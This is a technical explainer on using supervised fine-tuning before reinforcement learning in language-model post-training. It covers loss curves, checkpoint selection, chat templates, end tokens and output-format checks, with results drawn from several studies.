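Rombach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams in a strict JSON format. Software scored each valid diagram on syntactic quality (whether it followed the rules of the notation), pragmatic quality (whether its structure was simple enough to understand) and semantic quality (how closely it matched a reference diagram). The researchers ran reinforcement learning on each model with and without prior SFT on 1,552 examples, using group sequence policy optimisation, a relative of GRPO that updates whole responses rather than single tokens.

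When all three kinds of quality were weighted equally, adding SFT before reinforcement learning raised Llama's syntactic score from 0.664 to 0.926 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the pragmatic score by 0.049 and the semantic score by 0.036. Rombach and colleagues think that the untuned Llama's candidate diagrams were all so poor that comparing them gave the algorithm little more than noise.

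For Qwen, SFT made no significant difference to syntactic or pragmatic quality and lowered semantic quality by 0.032. Rombach and colleagues suggest that Qwen already handled the format well and that SFT tied it to the patterns in the training examples.

All these scores cover only valid diagrams, which can distort the comparison. The table gives Llama's syntactic scores under all six versions of the reward, with the last column recalculated to count every invalid output as zero.

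| Reward | With SFT: score (valid of 105) | Without SFT: score (valid of 105) | Invalid counted as zero: with / without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, main version | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) | 0.90 / 0.56 |
| Equal weights, second implementation | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) | 0.84 / 0.31 |
| Equal weights, no penalty for invalid output | 0.917 (99) | 0.850 (76) | 0.86 / 0.62 |
| Extra weight on syntactic quality | 0.662 (82) | 0.769 (26) | 0.52 / 0.19 |
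| Extra weight on pragmatic quality | 0.871 (82) | 0.836 (83) | 0.68 / 0.66 |
| Extra weight on semantic quality | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) | 0.29 / 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same reward formula in separately written code. Without SFT, one run produced many valid but poor diagrams, and the other produced a few good ones. This makes 0.262 an unreliable measure of what SFT contributed. The results are more consistent when invalid outputs count as zero. The model with SFT then scored higher under five of the six rewards, though only barely under one of them. Under the sixth, which favoured semantic quality, the model without SFT did much better.

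The same recalculation removes Qwen's apparent loss. Its semantic score under the main reward becomes 0.55 with SFT and 0.54 without, because SFT also led to more valid diagrams.

#### Customer support

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared the two starting points for an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. They used Qwen3.6-27B, with filtered GPT-5.5 responses as demonstrations. In the GRPO stage, a language model judged how well the agent's retrieved evidence supported each claim, and how fully the answer covered the verified claims in a human operator's reply. The reward was graded, but the judge could make mistakes.

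| Training | Text answers flagged for hallucination | Outcomes that met the customer's need | Conversations given a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| SFT | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4% | 74.2% | 77.0% |
| GRPO alone | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The agent trained by GRPO alone had the lowest hallucination rate and answered most often, but the agent that had SFT first met the customer's need more often. Their hallucination rates differ by only a few answers in a test of 500 conversations, which is too few to show which agent hallucinates less. The difference in how often they answered is much larger, with the GRPO-only agent giving an unflagged text answer in about 81% of conversations, compared with 70% for the agent that had SFT first.

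Stoianov and colleagues think that SFT passed on GPT-5.5's habits about when to answer, ask a question or hand over to a person, and that GRPO only partly reversed them. GPT-5.5 itself gave text answers in only about 71% of conversations, which fits this explanation. The team chose the agent trained by GRPO alone for deployment. They did not include the agent trained with both stages in their live trials, so the trials can't show which starting point would have served customers better.

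### When the stage is needed

Judging by these results, SFT is most useful when the starting model rarely succeeds. Yang and colleagues sampled about 30,700 responses over a training run. If the starting policy succeeded once in 1,000 attempts and did not improve, that run would produce about 31 successes. At one in 100,000, the most likely number would be zero. Training on demonstrations can raise the success rate before the compute-intensive sampling begins.

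A graded reward reduces the need for SFT. The untuned customer-support model hallucinated in more than two-thirds of its text answers, but some answers were better supported than others, so GRPO could reinforce the better ones from the start. A low score on the final measure is therefore a weaker reason for SFT than a set of samples that all receive the same reward.

Strict output formats make success rare, because one misplaced bracket can make an otherwise good answer worthless. However, the checkpoint does not have to master the format before reinforcement learning. After SFT alone, Llama produced valid process diagrams for only 36 of 105 descriptions. If that rate applied equally to every prompt, about 81% of groups of four samples would contain at least one valid diagram. That was evidently enough, since reinforcement learning with the main reward raised the count to 102. Developers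 can also enforce part of a format by restricting which tokens the model may choose, but this would not guarantee a valid diagram, because well-formed JSON can still break the rules of the notation.

Learned reward models create a different need for SFT, because the first responses must resemble those the reward model can judge, or training will follow scores that mean very little. A team could instead train the reward model on comparisons of the base model's outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues did. For a general assistant, though, many of those outputs would not be answers, and labellers would spend much of their time comparing failed responses.

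The case for SFT is also stronger when the base model has seen little instruction-like text. If a short prompt already makes the model answer questions and stop at the right place, it has less to learn from demonstrations. Rombach and colleagues recommend trying the untuned model on the task, or running a short trial of direct reinforcement learning, before doing SFT. Their results suggest repeating the reinforcement learning trial, since two runs with the same reward formula differed widely.

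## What training loss and validation loss can show

Teams usually track the progress of SFT by training loss and validation loss. Training loss measures how well the model predicts the demonstrations it is training on, and validation loss measures the same thing on demonstrations kept out of training. Both take little compute, because the model only assigns probabilities to existing text and doesn't generate any. Many teams therefore end the stage when training loss is flat or validation loss reaches its lowest point.

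### The loss and its mask

Each training example is a prompt followed by a response. If $z_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of example $i$, the usual SFT loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\log\pi_\theta(z_{i,t}\mid z_{i,<t})}{\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}}$$

The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for the tokens of the response, including the marker that ends it, and 0 for the prompt and for padding. The prompt is part of the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict it. A response token with a probability of 1 under the model adds nothing to the sum, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. These values are in nats because the logarithm is natural. Some researchers instead report perplexity, $e^L$, which ranks checkpoints in the same order.

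The model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding text, never from its own output. The loss therefore doesn't measure how the model continues after its own mistakes. It also averages over tokens rather than responses, so a 400-token response has ten times the weight of a 40-token one.

### What a flat loss leaves unknown

Suppose that in a context $c$, meaning the prompt and the response so far, the demonstrators choose the next token $y$ with probability $q(y\mid c)$. Writing $-\log\pi_\theta$ as $-\log q+\log(q/\pi_\theta)$ and averaging over their choices gives

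$$E_{y\sim q}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c)\big]=\underbrace{-\sum_y q(y\mid c)\log q(y\mid c)}_{\text{entropy of the demonstrators}}+\underbrace{\sum_y q(y\mid c)\log\frac{q(y\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence from demonstrators to model}}$$

Training can remove the KL divergence but cannot reduce the entropy, which depends only on how varied the demonstrators' choices are.

The same loss can come from variation among the demonstrators or from error in the model. If half the demonstrators open a reply with "Yes" and half with "Sure", the best a model can do is give each word a probability of 0.5. Its loss at that position is then 0.69, all of it entropy. If every demonstrator answers a sum with "7", a model that gives "7" a probability of 0.5 also has a loss of 0.69, but all of it is error.

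The entropy is constant, so when the expected loss goes flat, the divergence has stopped falling. It may be near zero or far above it, and a team can't tell which without knowing the entropy. If another language model wrote the demonstrations and the team has its token probabilities, the average of $-\log q$ over its unfiltered samples is a fair estimate of the entropy. This method doesn't work for human labellers, because no such probabilities exist for them.

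The lowest achievable loss also varies widely between datasets. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from customers of their employer, Baseten. The choice of dataset explained between 56% and 87% of the variance in final validation loss, while batch size and learning rate each explained at most 7%. Datasets with more response tokens ended with higher losses. A loss of 0.6 on one task and 0.9 on another is therefore no evidence that a model has learned the first task better. O'Neill and colleagues instead compare datasets by the improvement over the model before fine-tuning.

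A small remaining divergence can matter in long responses. If a model matches the demonstrators except that it spreads 5% of its probability over tokens they would never write, its loss is only 0.05 above the minimum. At that rate, a 100-token response has about a 99.4% chance of containing at least one such token.

### What else flattens or lowers the curve

The decomposition applies to demonstrations the model was not trained on. On the training set, loss can fall below the demonstrators' entropy because the model can memorise which of several good responses was paired with each prompt. Training loss can then approach zero without the model getting better at answering new prompts.

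#### A decaying learning rate

Most SFT runs lower the learning rate during training, often along a cosine curve that ends near zero. By the end, the weights barely change, so the loss levels off at whatever value it has reached.

O'Neill and colleagues tested the effect by repeating some of their Qwen3-8B runs with a constant learning rate. These runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the best value, the constant rate gave a lower validation loss in all six matched comparisons, by 0.0175 nats on average, because the decay had ended learning too early. At the best value, 0.001, the decaying schedule gave a lower loss in all six, by 0.0448 nats on average, probably because smaller final steps reduce the random movement of the weights. So the schedule may cause a drop in loss near the end of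 training, or a plateau.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using demonstrations from a stronger model and schedules of three, five and seven epochs. With one demonstration per question, the three-epoch run finished with 49.7% of answers correct. The seven-epoch run had reached 51.7% after three epochs, when its learning rate was still high, and later peaked at 52.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so this single comparison is only suggestive.

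#### Memorised repeats

In the first epoch, every batch is new to the model, so training loss is close to a validation measurement. From the second epoch on, the model has seen every example before, and training loss often drops in a step at each epoch boundary. In the search-agent runs, validation loss rose in steps at the same boundaries.

Repeats can also occur across the training and validation data. Collections of mathematics problems often contain several rewordings of one question, and if some are in each set, a model can lower its validation loss by memorising. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept all versions of a question in the same set. Their 305 validation examples for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, came from only 244 original questions.

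*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a similar precaution for InstructGPT. OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 prompts per customer, and put each customer's prompts entirely in the training, validation or test set. The validation loss then measured how well the model predicted responses to requests from customers outside the training set, which is closer to how a deployed model is used.

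#### A wrong mask

If the mask leaves prompt tokens in the loss, easily predicted prompt text can make the average loss low even when the model predicts the response poorly. In an invented example, a fixed 300-token system prompt has a loss of 0.01 nats per token once the model has memorised it, and a 100-token response has a loss of 1.2 nats per token. The correct loss is 1.2, but including the prompt tokens lowers it to about 0.31, which looks like the loss of a well-trained model.

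A mask can also be too wide and exclude tokens the model should learn. The padding shortcut that Huang and colleagues warned about removes the end marker from the loss, so the curve looks normal although the model is not learning to stop. Validation loss won't reveal either error if it uses the same masking code. Printing a few examples and checking exactly which tokens count toward the loss will reveal both.

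To save time, Chang and colleagues computed validation loss within a 512-token window, then checked it against the loss on complete responses. Both methods led to the same checkpoint in all 60 mathematics runs they compared.

### What convergence does establish

Loss is a good way to detect failed training. O'Neill and colleagues accepted a run only if its validation loss fell below that of the untrained model under the same mask. Of 1,008 planned runs, 970 passed. All 38 failures were LoRA runs at the highest learning rate in the sweep, 0.003, and 16 of them involved Llama 3.1 8B. Another 24 runs, all at that learning rate, passed but ended with a loss well above their lowest.

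If training loss falls and then levels off, this shows that the examples reached the model, that the updates worked, and that more steps with the same settings would probably change little. If validation loss falls similarly, this shows that what the model learned also applies to new demonstrations from the same source.

Validation loss can also help to rank settings. O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to score outputs for each of their four tasks, and compared the scores with the losses. With the model, dataset and training recipe held fixed, the rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. The relationship did not hold across model families, so a Llama checkpoint with a lower loss than a Qwen checkpoint was not reliably better.

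Their data probably made the agreement stronger than it would be elsewhere. A model had drafted each demonstration and revised it until it passed the task's evaluation, and the judge later applied the same criteria. Imitating such data well is almost the same as doing well on the test. Human demonstrations are less uniform, and a model also lowers its loss by accurately predicting the careless ones.

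### How validation loss can rise while outputs improve

The logarithm punishes confident errors heavily, which allows loss and output quality to move in opposite directions. In an invented example, an early checkpoint gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.7 at 80% of positions and 0.1 at the rest. Its validation loss is

$$-0.8\log0.7-0.2\log0.1\approx0.75$$

After more training, the model gives the demonstrated token 0.95 at 85% of positions and 0.005 at the rest:

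$$-0.85\log0.95-0.15\log0.005\approx0.84$$

The loss is about 12% higher at the later checkpoint, yet a token sampled from that checkpoint matches the demonstration 81% of the time on average, up from 58% at the earlier one. Nearly all of the later loss comes from the 15% of positions where the model assigns high probability to a different token. Some of these alternatives will be mistakes, but others will be equally good wording.

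The later checkpoint may well be better if the model goes straight to users. It has a drawback as a starting policy for reinforcement learning, because at those 15% of positions the demonstrated token now appears once in 200 samples instead of once in ten. If that token begins a better line of reasoning, reinforcement learning has far fewer chances to find it. The rise in validation loss is a sign of this narrowing, even when the outputs look better.

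#### Evidence from chat models, agents and mathematics

In 2023, researchers fine-tuned LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Perplexity on held-out text rose during training while the quality of the responses kept improving, so the researchers chose a checkpoint by looking at its answers to a small development set instead of relying on perplexity.

*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) reports a chat model that scored much higher at a later checkpoint than at the one with the lowest validation loss. Its developers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model on about 4,000 synthetic examples. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, from epoch 2, won 16.5% of comparisons, and the one from epoch 11 won 29.77%. The developers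 had picked epoch 11 using the same kind of automatic judge on 100 held-out prompts, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

The search agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* show the same pattern on questions with known answers. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the agent's success rate always peaked in the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint by validation loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. Agents are a particularly hard case for validation loss because it covers only situations that the demonstrator reached, while a search agent has to continue from its own queries and results, including bad ones.

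Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss reduced accuracy less on mathematics problems with a single response. Chang and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout 75 fine-tuning runs and found that this checkpoint was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32). In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, the difference was 0.96 points.

Choosing checkpoints by accuracy was not much better than keeping the last one either. When they chose by generated answers to about 300 validation problems, the result beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points but beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01, with an interval that included both negative and positive differences. They also showed that scoring a checkpoint on the same problems used to choose it can easily exaggerate its advantage. The checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test problems beat the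 last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 on the other.

This kind of inflation affects the search-agent figures too, because the best checkpoint was chosen and scored on the same 3,000 questions. It is unlikely to explain gaps of four or more points on a set that large. The last checkpoint is a sensible default only when the developers have fixed a moderate length of training in advance, as Chang and colleagues did with budgets of 249 to 756 steps.

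The customer tasks at Baseten fit the pattern less closely. After about two epochs, validation loss began to rise, judged quality stopped improving, and general instruction-following got worse. Adding new examples lowered the loss but did not raise the best number of epochs above about two. The demonstrations already met the test's criteria, so the model may have had little to gain from repeating them.

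All of these experiments measured the model directly after SFT. A checkpoint that gives better answers at that point could still be a worse starting point for the later stages.

### InstructGPT's two supervised models

For InstructGPT, OpenAI made this choice using different criteria for different models. Accounts of the project often conflate these models, giving the impression that PPO began from one trained for 16 epochs.

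| | Supervised baseline | Starting point for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 epochs of demonstrations | 2 epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in |
| Criterion for selection | Score from the reward model | Low validation loss on both demonstrations and pretraining text |

The baseline began to overfit by validation loss after one epoch, but OpenAI kept training because further epochs raised both the reward model's scores and labellers' ratings. For the PPO starting point, OpenAI compared several peak learning rates and chose one with low losses on both kinds of held-out text.

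Each criterion suits how the model was used. Choosing the baseline by reward-model score made the comparison with PPO fairer, since PPO optimises that score. PPO would train the starting model further, and a low loss on pretraining text suggested that this model had not already lost too much of the base model's knowledge.

A team running the pipeline for the first time cannot use the first criterion, because it has no reward model when its first SFT run ends. OpenAI was past its first SFT run and had already offered customers earlier InstructGPT models trained only on demonstrations. A new team could ask labellers to compare samples from a few checkpoints, and later use their choices to train the reward model. It could also use a public reward model, but it might then select for preferences that its own labellers don't share.

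### Choosing a checkpoint for preference training

Two papers from 2026 give apparently opposite advice about the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The first, *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examines preference training in which the supervised checkpoint serves as both the starting policy and the reference model. The researchers found that the choice of checkpoint makes a large difference to the result, and that the one with the lowest loss often does poorly. Their explanation is that SFT trains a model to imitate, whereas preference training depends on how well the model separates good responses from bad ones.

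Validation loss cannot measure that separation, because it is calculated only from the demonstrated response. Suppose a prompt has a preferred and a rejected response of 100 tokens each, and a hypothetical checkpoint A has a loss of 0.75 per token on the preferred response and 0.70 on the rejected one. Checkpoint B has losses of 0.84 and 1.20. A has the lower loss on the preferred response, even though it gives the rejected one about 150 times as much probability ($e^{5}$) and B clearly favours the preferred one.

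This matters for DPO because a policy that starts from A has to overcome a preference for the wrong answer before its samples improve. In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, in which ambiguous pairs can dominate the DPO updates and make the policy generalise worse if the reference model agrees poorly with human preferences. To address this, they keep the reference model and discard some of the pairs on which it disagrees with the labels.

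Li and colleagues instead choose a different reference model. Their measure, RewardRank, estimates how well each candidate checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective, without further training. A team could make a similar rough check by counting how often a checkpoint assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Raw probabilities favour short responses, so they would need some correction for length.

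With Hugging Face's training recipe for Zephyr, choosing the reference by RewardRank raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines. A relative gain of that size would raise a win rate from 10% to 16.8%. This is the largest gain that Li and colleagues report, so the gain in a typical project is likely to be smaller.

The practice they criticise is still common. *StageWell* (2026), which fine-tuned models for supportive conversations in Chinese, kept the SFT checkpoint with the lowest loss on a random 1% of the data before moving to DPO. In the DPO stage, however, its developers gave priority to their evaluation metric when the loss kept falling but the metric did not improve.

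### Choosing when to switch to checked answers

The second paper comes to a more favourable view of validation loss, in a setting without preference data. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 mathematics solutions derived from DeepSeek-R1, then applied variants of GRPO with automatically checked answers. They started reinforcement learning from many points along the SFT run and fitted a curve to each result. Leaving out a small offset, the curve is

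$$P(x)=P_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{A-P_{\text{SFT}}}{1+(x/C)^{-B}}$$

$P(x)$ is the average benchmark score after an amount $x$ of reinforcement learning compute, and $P_{\text{SFT}}$ is the score of the supervised checkpoint. $A$ is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises. Ding and colleagues use "plasticity" for the difference $A-P_{\text{SFT}}$, the improvement still available from reinforcement learning.

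In the main comparison, reinforcement learning without SFT had a fitted ceiling of 74.3 points, SFT alone reached 76.9, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 78.1. The first figure is an extrapolation, and the other two are measured scores. The comparison also favours SFT because the supervised model learned from hundreds of thousands of solutions by a much stronger model, while the reinforcement learning run received only problems and answers. Reinforcement learning was ahead when compute was low, reaching about 71.5 points within 25 exaFLOPs ($25\times10^{18}$ operations), compared with 69.8 for SFT.

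#### The stopping point

Ding and colleagues classified the checkpoints in each SFT run by validation loss. A checkpoint is stable if its loss is within 2% of the minimum, mildly overfitted if the loss has risen by 2% to 10%, and severely overfitted beyond that. The best ceilings generally came from stable checkpoints, but on one dataset of easier problems, the best came from a mildly overfitted one.

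With the largest dataset, delaying the switch from 69.8 to 698.4 exaFLOPs of SFT raised the ceiling from 80.7 to 84.0. But the first checkpoint, at 34.9 exaFLOPs, had a ceiling of 82.5, higher than any of the next four. Fitted ceilings evidently vary by a point or two for reasons unrelated to the amount of SFT. The average ceiling still rose, from 80.9 for the first five checkpoints to 83.3 for the seven later ones.

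The clearest warning comes from the easier dataset, where the model's own score after very long training was 73.3, only 1.5 points below its best. But its ceiling had dropped from 78.8 at its highest to 74.4, leaving about one point for reinforcement learning to add. Judged on accuracy alone, this checkpoint would have looked almost as good as the earlier ones, but its validation loss was plainly too high. This is one checkpoint on one dataset, but it fits the earlier example of a model that gives better answers and has fewer alternatives left.

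The 2% and 10% limits may not suit other data. Suppose the minimum loss is 0.80. If 0.70 of it is the demonstrators' entropy, a 10% rise in loss nearly doubles the divergence, from 0.10 to 0.18. If the entropy is 0.10, the same rise raises the divergence only from 0.70 to 0.78. A team has to train past the minimum to locate it, so the team needs to save checkpoints along the way.

A second model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave similar results. The best score after reinforcement learning was 70.4 when training started from a stable checkpoint and 65.5 when it started from an earlier one. Each of these runs had only 200 steps, which favours checkpoints that start with a higher score.

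#### Why the two findings can both hold

Ding and colleagues did no preference training. When reinforcement learning uses checked answers, the supervised checkpoint has to generate varied attempts, and a validation loss near its minimum is reasonable evidence that it still can. DPO uses existing responses, and its objective directly includes the checkpoint's relative probabilities for the two responses in each pair. Those probabilities are not necessarily related to validation loss.

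Their advice also allows any checkpoint within 2% of the lowest loss, and sometimes a later one, rather than only the checkpoint at the minimum. Practitioners could use a measure like RewardRank to choose among them. Neither paper provides a direct test for RLHF with a learned reward model and PPO.

### Choosing a dataset

Ding and colleagues also used validation loss to compare datasets. They trained on each of five collections and measured the lowest loss on the same 199 held-out problems and solutions. Three of the collections had 102,000 examples each and differed in difficulty.

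| SFT dataset | Qwen2.5-7B: lowest loss | Qwen2.5-7B: highest fitted ceiling | Llama 3.2 3B: lowest loss | Llama 3.2 3B: best score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 889,000 examples | 0.37 | 84.0 | 0.44 | 70.4 |
| 102,000, hard | 0.40 | 82.8 | 0.50 | 56.4 |
| 102,000, mixed | 0.42 | 79.7 | 0.54 | 55.3 |
| 102,000, easy | 0.44 | 78.8 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 examples | 0.51 | 77.3 | 0.71 | 25.0 |

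The order is the same in every column. The correlation between lowest loss and final result was −0.92 for Qwen and −0.96 for Llama. If this holds more widely, a team could compare datasets after SFT alone, without running reinforcement learning on each. In separate experiments on mathematics, Kang and colleagues also found that loss on held-out examples helped predict results after reinforcement learning.

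However, both correlations are based on only five datasets, and the largest and smallest strongly influence them. A team could guess without a validation loss that a model would learn more from 889,000 solutions than from 1,000. The three datasets of equal size are a more informative test, and validation loss ranked them correctly for both models.

The losses can be compared because all the models were tested on the same held-out solutions, which removes the difference in entropy that made losses incomparable across the Baseten tasks. If each dataset had its own validation set, a dataset of short, formulaic answers would get a low loss even if the model learned little from it.

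A shared validation set is also biased. The 199 solutions were in the style of DeepSeek-R1, like the training data, and Ding and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to solutions by people or other models. A model trained on concise human solutions could have a high loss on R1's long reasoning traces purely because the styles differ. Checking the answers each model generates would be a safer way to compare such datasets than using the loss.

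## What checks of output format can show

Developers calculate loss on text that demonstrators wrote, so they also need to look at what the checkpoint writes on its own. Format is the easiest thing to check. A response is on-format if it uses the markers that separate speakers correctly, ends with the right token, puts its answer where a program can find it, uses the expected language, has a reasonable length, and stops before inventing a new message from the user. Failing any of these checks can spoil the next stage even if the content is good.

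The markers come from a chat template, which Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* compares to a grammar for conversations. The template labels each message as system (the developer's standing instructions), user or assistant. It then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, after which the model should write one response and an end token.

### The end token and the reward model

In RLHF with a learned reward model, a response needs an end token to receive a valid score. Huang and colleagues trained a summarisation reward model that outputs a number at every token, but the numbers before the end token are not valid scores and are almost always negative.

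To find the end token, their code looks for the first padding token and steps back one position. If there is no padding, it takes the last token, whatever that is. If a developer uses one token both for padding and for ending responses, the first "padding" token is the end token itself, so the same code would read the score one position too early, at the last word of the response. This is a second problem with the shortcut that stops a model from learning to finish. The shortcut is common because GPT-2 has no official padding token, as Huang and colleagues explained in an earlier reproduction of OpenAI's code.

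Their PPO code samples exactly 53 tokens for each summary, the length of the longest human one. It keeps sampling past any end token, then replaces everything after the first end token with padding. A checkpoint that wrote good 60-token summaries would therefore never produce an end token within the limit, and each summary would receive the fixed reward of −1.

In one example, the base model repeated the title of a Reddit post as a question, wrote "A:" and gave advice until it ran out of tokens. The reward model's output was −6.7, but this number means little because the text had no end token. Some technical differences are harmless, however, such as padding prompts on the left instead of the right, which changed the largest reward model's average score by only about 0.0005.

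### Length, structure, language and invented turns

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models without SFT, using rewards based on checking mathematics answers. They tracked the share of responses cut off at the token limit because, early in training, base models often failed to stop. A response cut off before its final answer earns no reward, even if its reasoning is good.

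For most of the models Zeng and colleagues trained, this share stayed below 5%. It remained high for Mistral 7B, whose responses were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Average length alone would not have shown this, so they also measured the average length of the responses that stopped normally.

A program that checks answers must first find them in the response. The reward program in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) extracts the text between two answer tags and gives 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for anything else, so a correct answer outside the tags gets 0. If every response puts its answer outside the tags, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

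In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a similar case, a graph-search task that their base model never solved. Denser rewards, diversity incentives and better credit assignment all failed to get training started, but adding easier problems worked. Easier problems would not help with a parsing fault, because the program would reject correct answers to those too.

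Relaxing the parser is often better than demanding perfect format from the model. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that did not put its answer in a required box. Llama 3.1 8B wrote longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which followed the format from the start, did worse later in training. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping answers checkable while leaving the model free in other respects. For verifiable rewards, some malformed responses are not a reason to reject a checkpoint, as Rombach and colleagues also showed with process diagrams.

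An answer checker usually ignores language faults, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero could mix languages without losing reward. A reward model does score the text, but it may have been trained on little text in that language. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that a classifier labelled about 96% of the InstructGPT dataset as English. The finished model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

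If a model invents extra turns, a reward model or an automatic checker can score the wrong text. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model answered, then wrote and answered another question. A reward model would have to score both answers together. A checker that takes the last number in a response could grade the answer to an invented problem instead of the one in the prompt.

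### When the template does not suit the model

A checkpoint can also fail because prompts in the next stage have an unfamiliar format. The clearest measurements of this come from base models tested on mathematics problems with checked answers. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math models with the question alone, with Qwen's mathematics template, and with the R1 template, which asks for reasoning and an answer inside tags. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five benchmarks before any further training.

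| Base model | Question alone | Qwen-Math template | R1 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1% | 24.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2% | 26.5% | 0.0% |

On MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, the larger model solved 69% of problems when given only the question and none with the R1 template. Llama and DeepSeek base models, however, were more likely to answer the question with the R1 template. A template works well if it resembles text the model has trained on, so after SFT the natural choice is the template used in the demonstrations.

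Reinforcement learning can repair a mismatch. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model under all three conditions and reached about 40% in each, given a suitable set of questions. With the R1 template, however, narrow question sets lowered the final accuracy. They conclude that the template had destroyed abilities that reinforcement learning then rebuilt.

A mismatch also makes the later stage look better than it is. The score rose 32 points, from 7.9% to 40%, but the same model already scored 33.1% without a template, and the gain over that score is about seven points. These runs had no KL penalty. With one, the reference model would use the same unsuitable template, and the penalty would keep the policy close to the reference model's poor responses.

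Even a model's own chat template can lower its score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without their native chat templates, and all six were less accurate with them. The comparison involved no training, so it shows only that developers should measure a template's effect and not assume it is small. The template may matter less when choosing between training methods. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that a method combining SFT and reinforcement learning beat its competitors under each of three templates, although its scores could have varied between them.

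The template includes details as small as a space. Huang and colleagues ended each prompt with "TL;DR:" and no trailing space, and began each summary with a space, because a misplaced space can change how the tokenizer splits the text.

Faults can also come from the training data. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a reader's summary of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), describes a bug that removed the system message from every training example. The model appeared to follow instructions perfectly in automated evaluations, and the team discovered that it ignored system prompts only after chatting with it themselves. A format check should therefore include system messages with easily verified instructions, such as to reply in a particular language.

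### Sampling under the conditions of the next stage

Scoring demonstrations token by token misses most of these faults. A model may give the end token a high probability after a complete human answer but never reach a similar point in its own answer. To find these faults, developers have to give the model only the prompt and let it write the whole response.

The sampling temperature matters because it controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples each token with the probability it assigned to that token. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.6 where a response should stop. At temperature 0 the model stops there every time, but at temperature 1 it keeps writing in 40% of samples.

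OpenAI used temperature 1 to generate responses for InstructGPT's PPO stage, while Huang and colleagues used 0.7 for PPO, so a team can't assume a standard value. For InstructGPT's automatic benchmarks, OpenAI used temperature 0 and cut each output at the first line break. Those settings are reasonable for short answers, but they would hide a model's failure to stop.

The safest check is to run the next stage's generation and scoring code with the same template, token limit, stopping rules and parser, but without updating the weights. Developers should also look at the raw tokens, because many tools hide special tokens when they display text, and software that cuts the output at a user marker hides any extra turns the model generated.

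### How many samples, and from which prompts

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 for 300 samples gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01$$

If a check finds no malformed responses in 300 samples, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With two failures in 300, the bound is about 2.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the check can't confirm that. InstructGPT's PPO stage had 256,000 episodes, so a failure rate of 1% would mean about 2,560 malformed responses, or about five in each batch of 512. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples without a failure.

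The calculation applies to the checkpoint before reinforcement learning changes it. It also assumes independent samples. If a team takes ten responses to each of 30 prompts, and whether a response fails depends entirely on the prompt, the team effectively has only 30 samples, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

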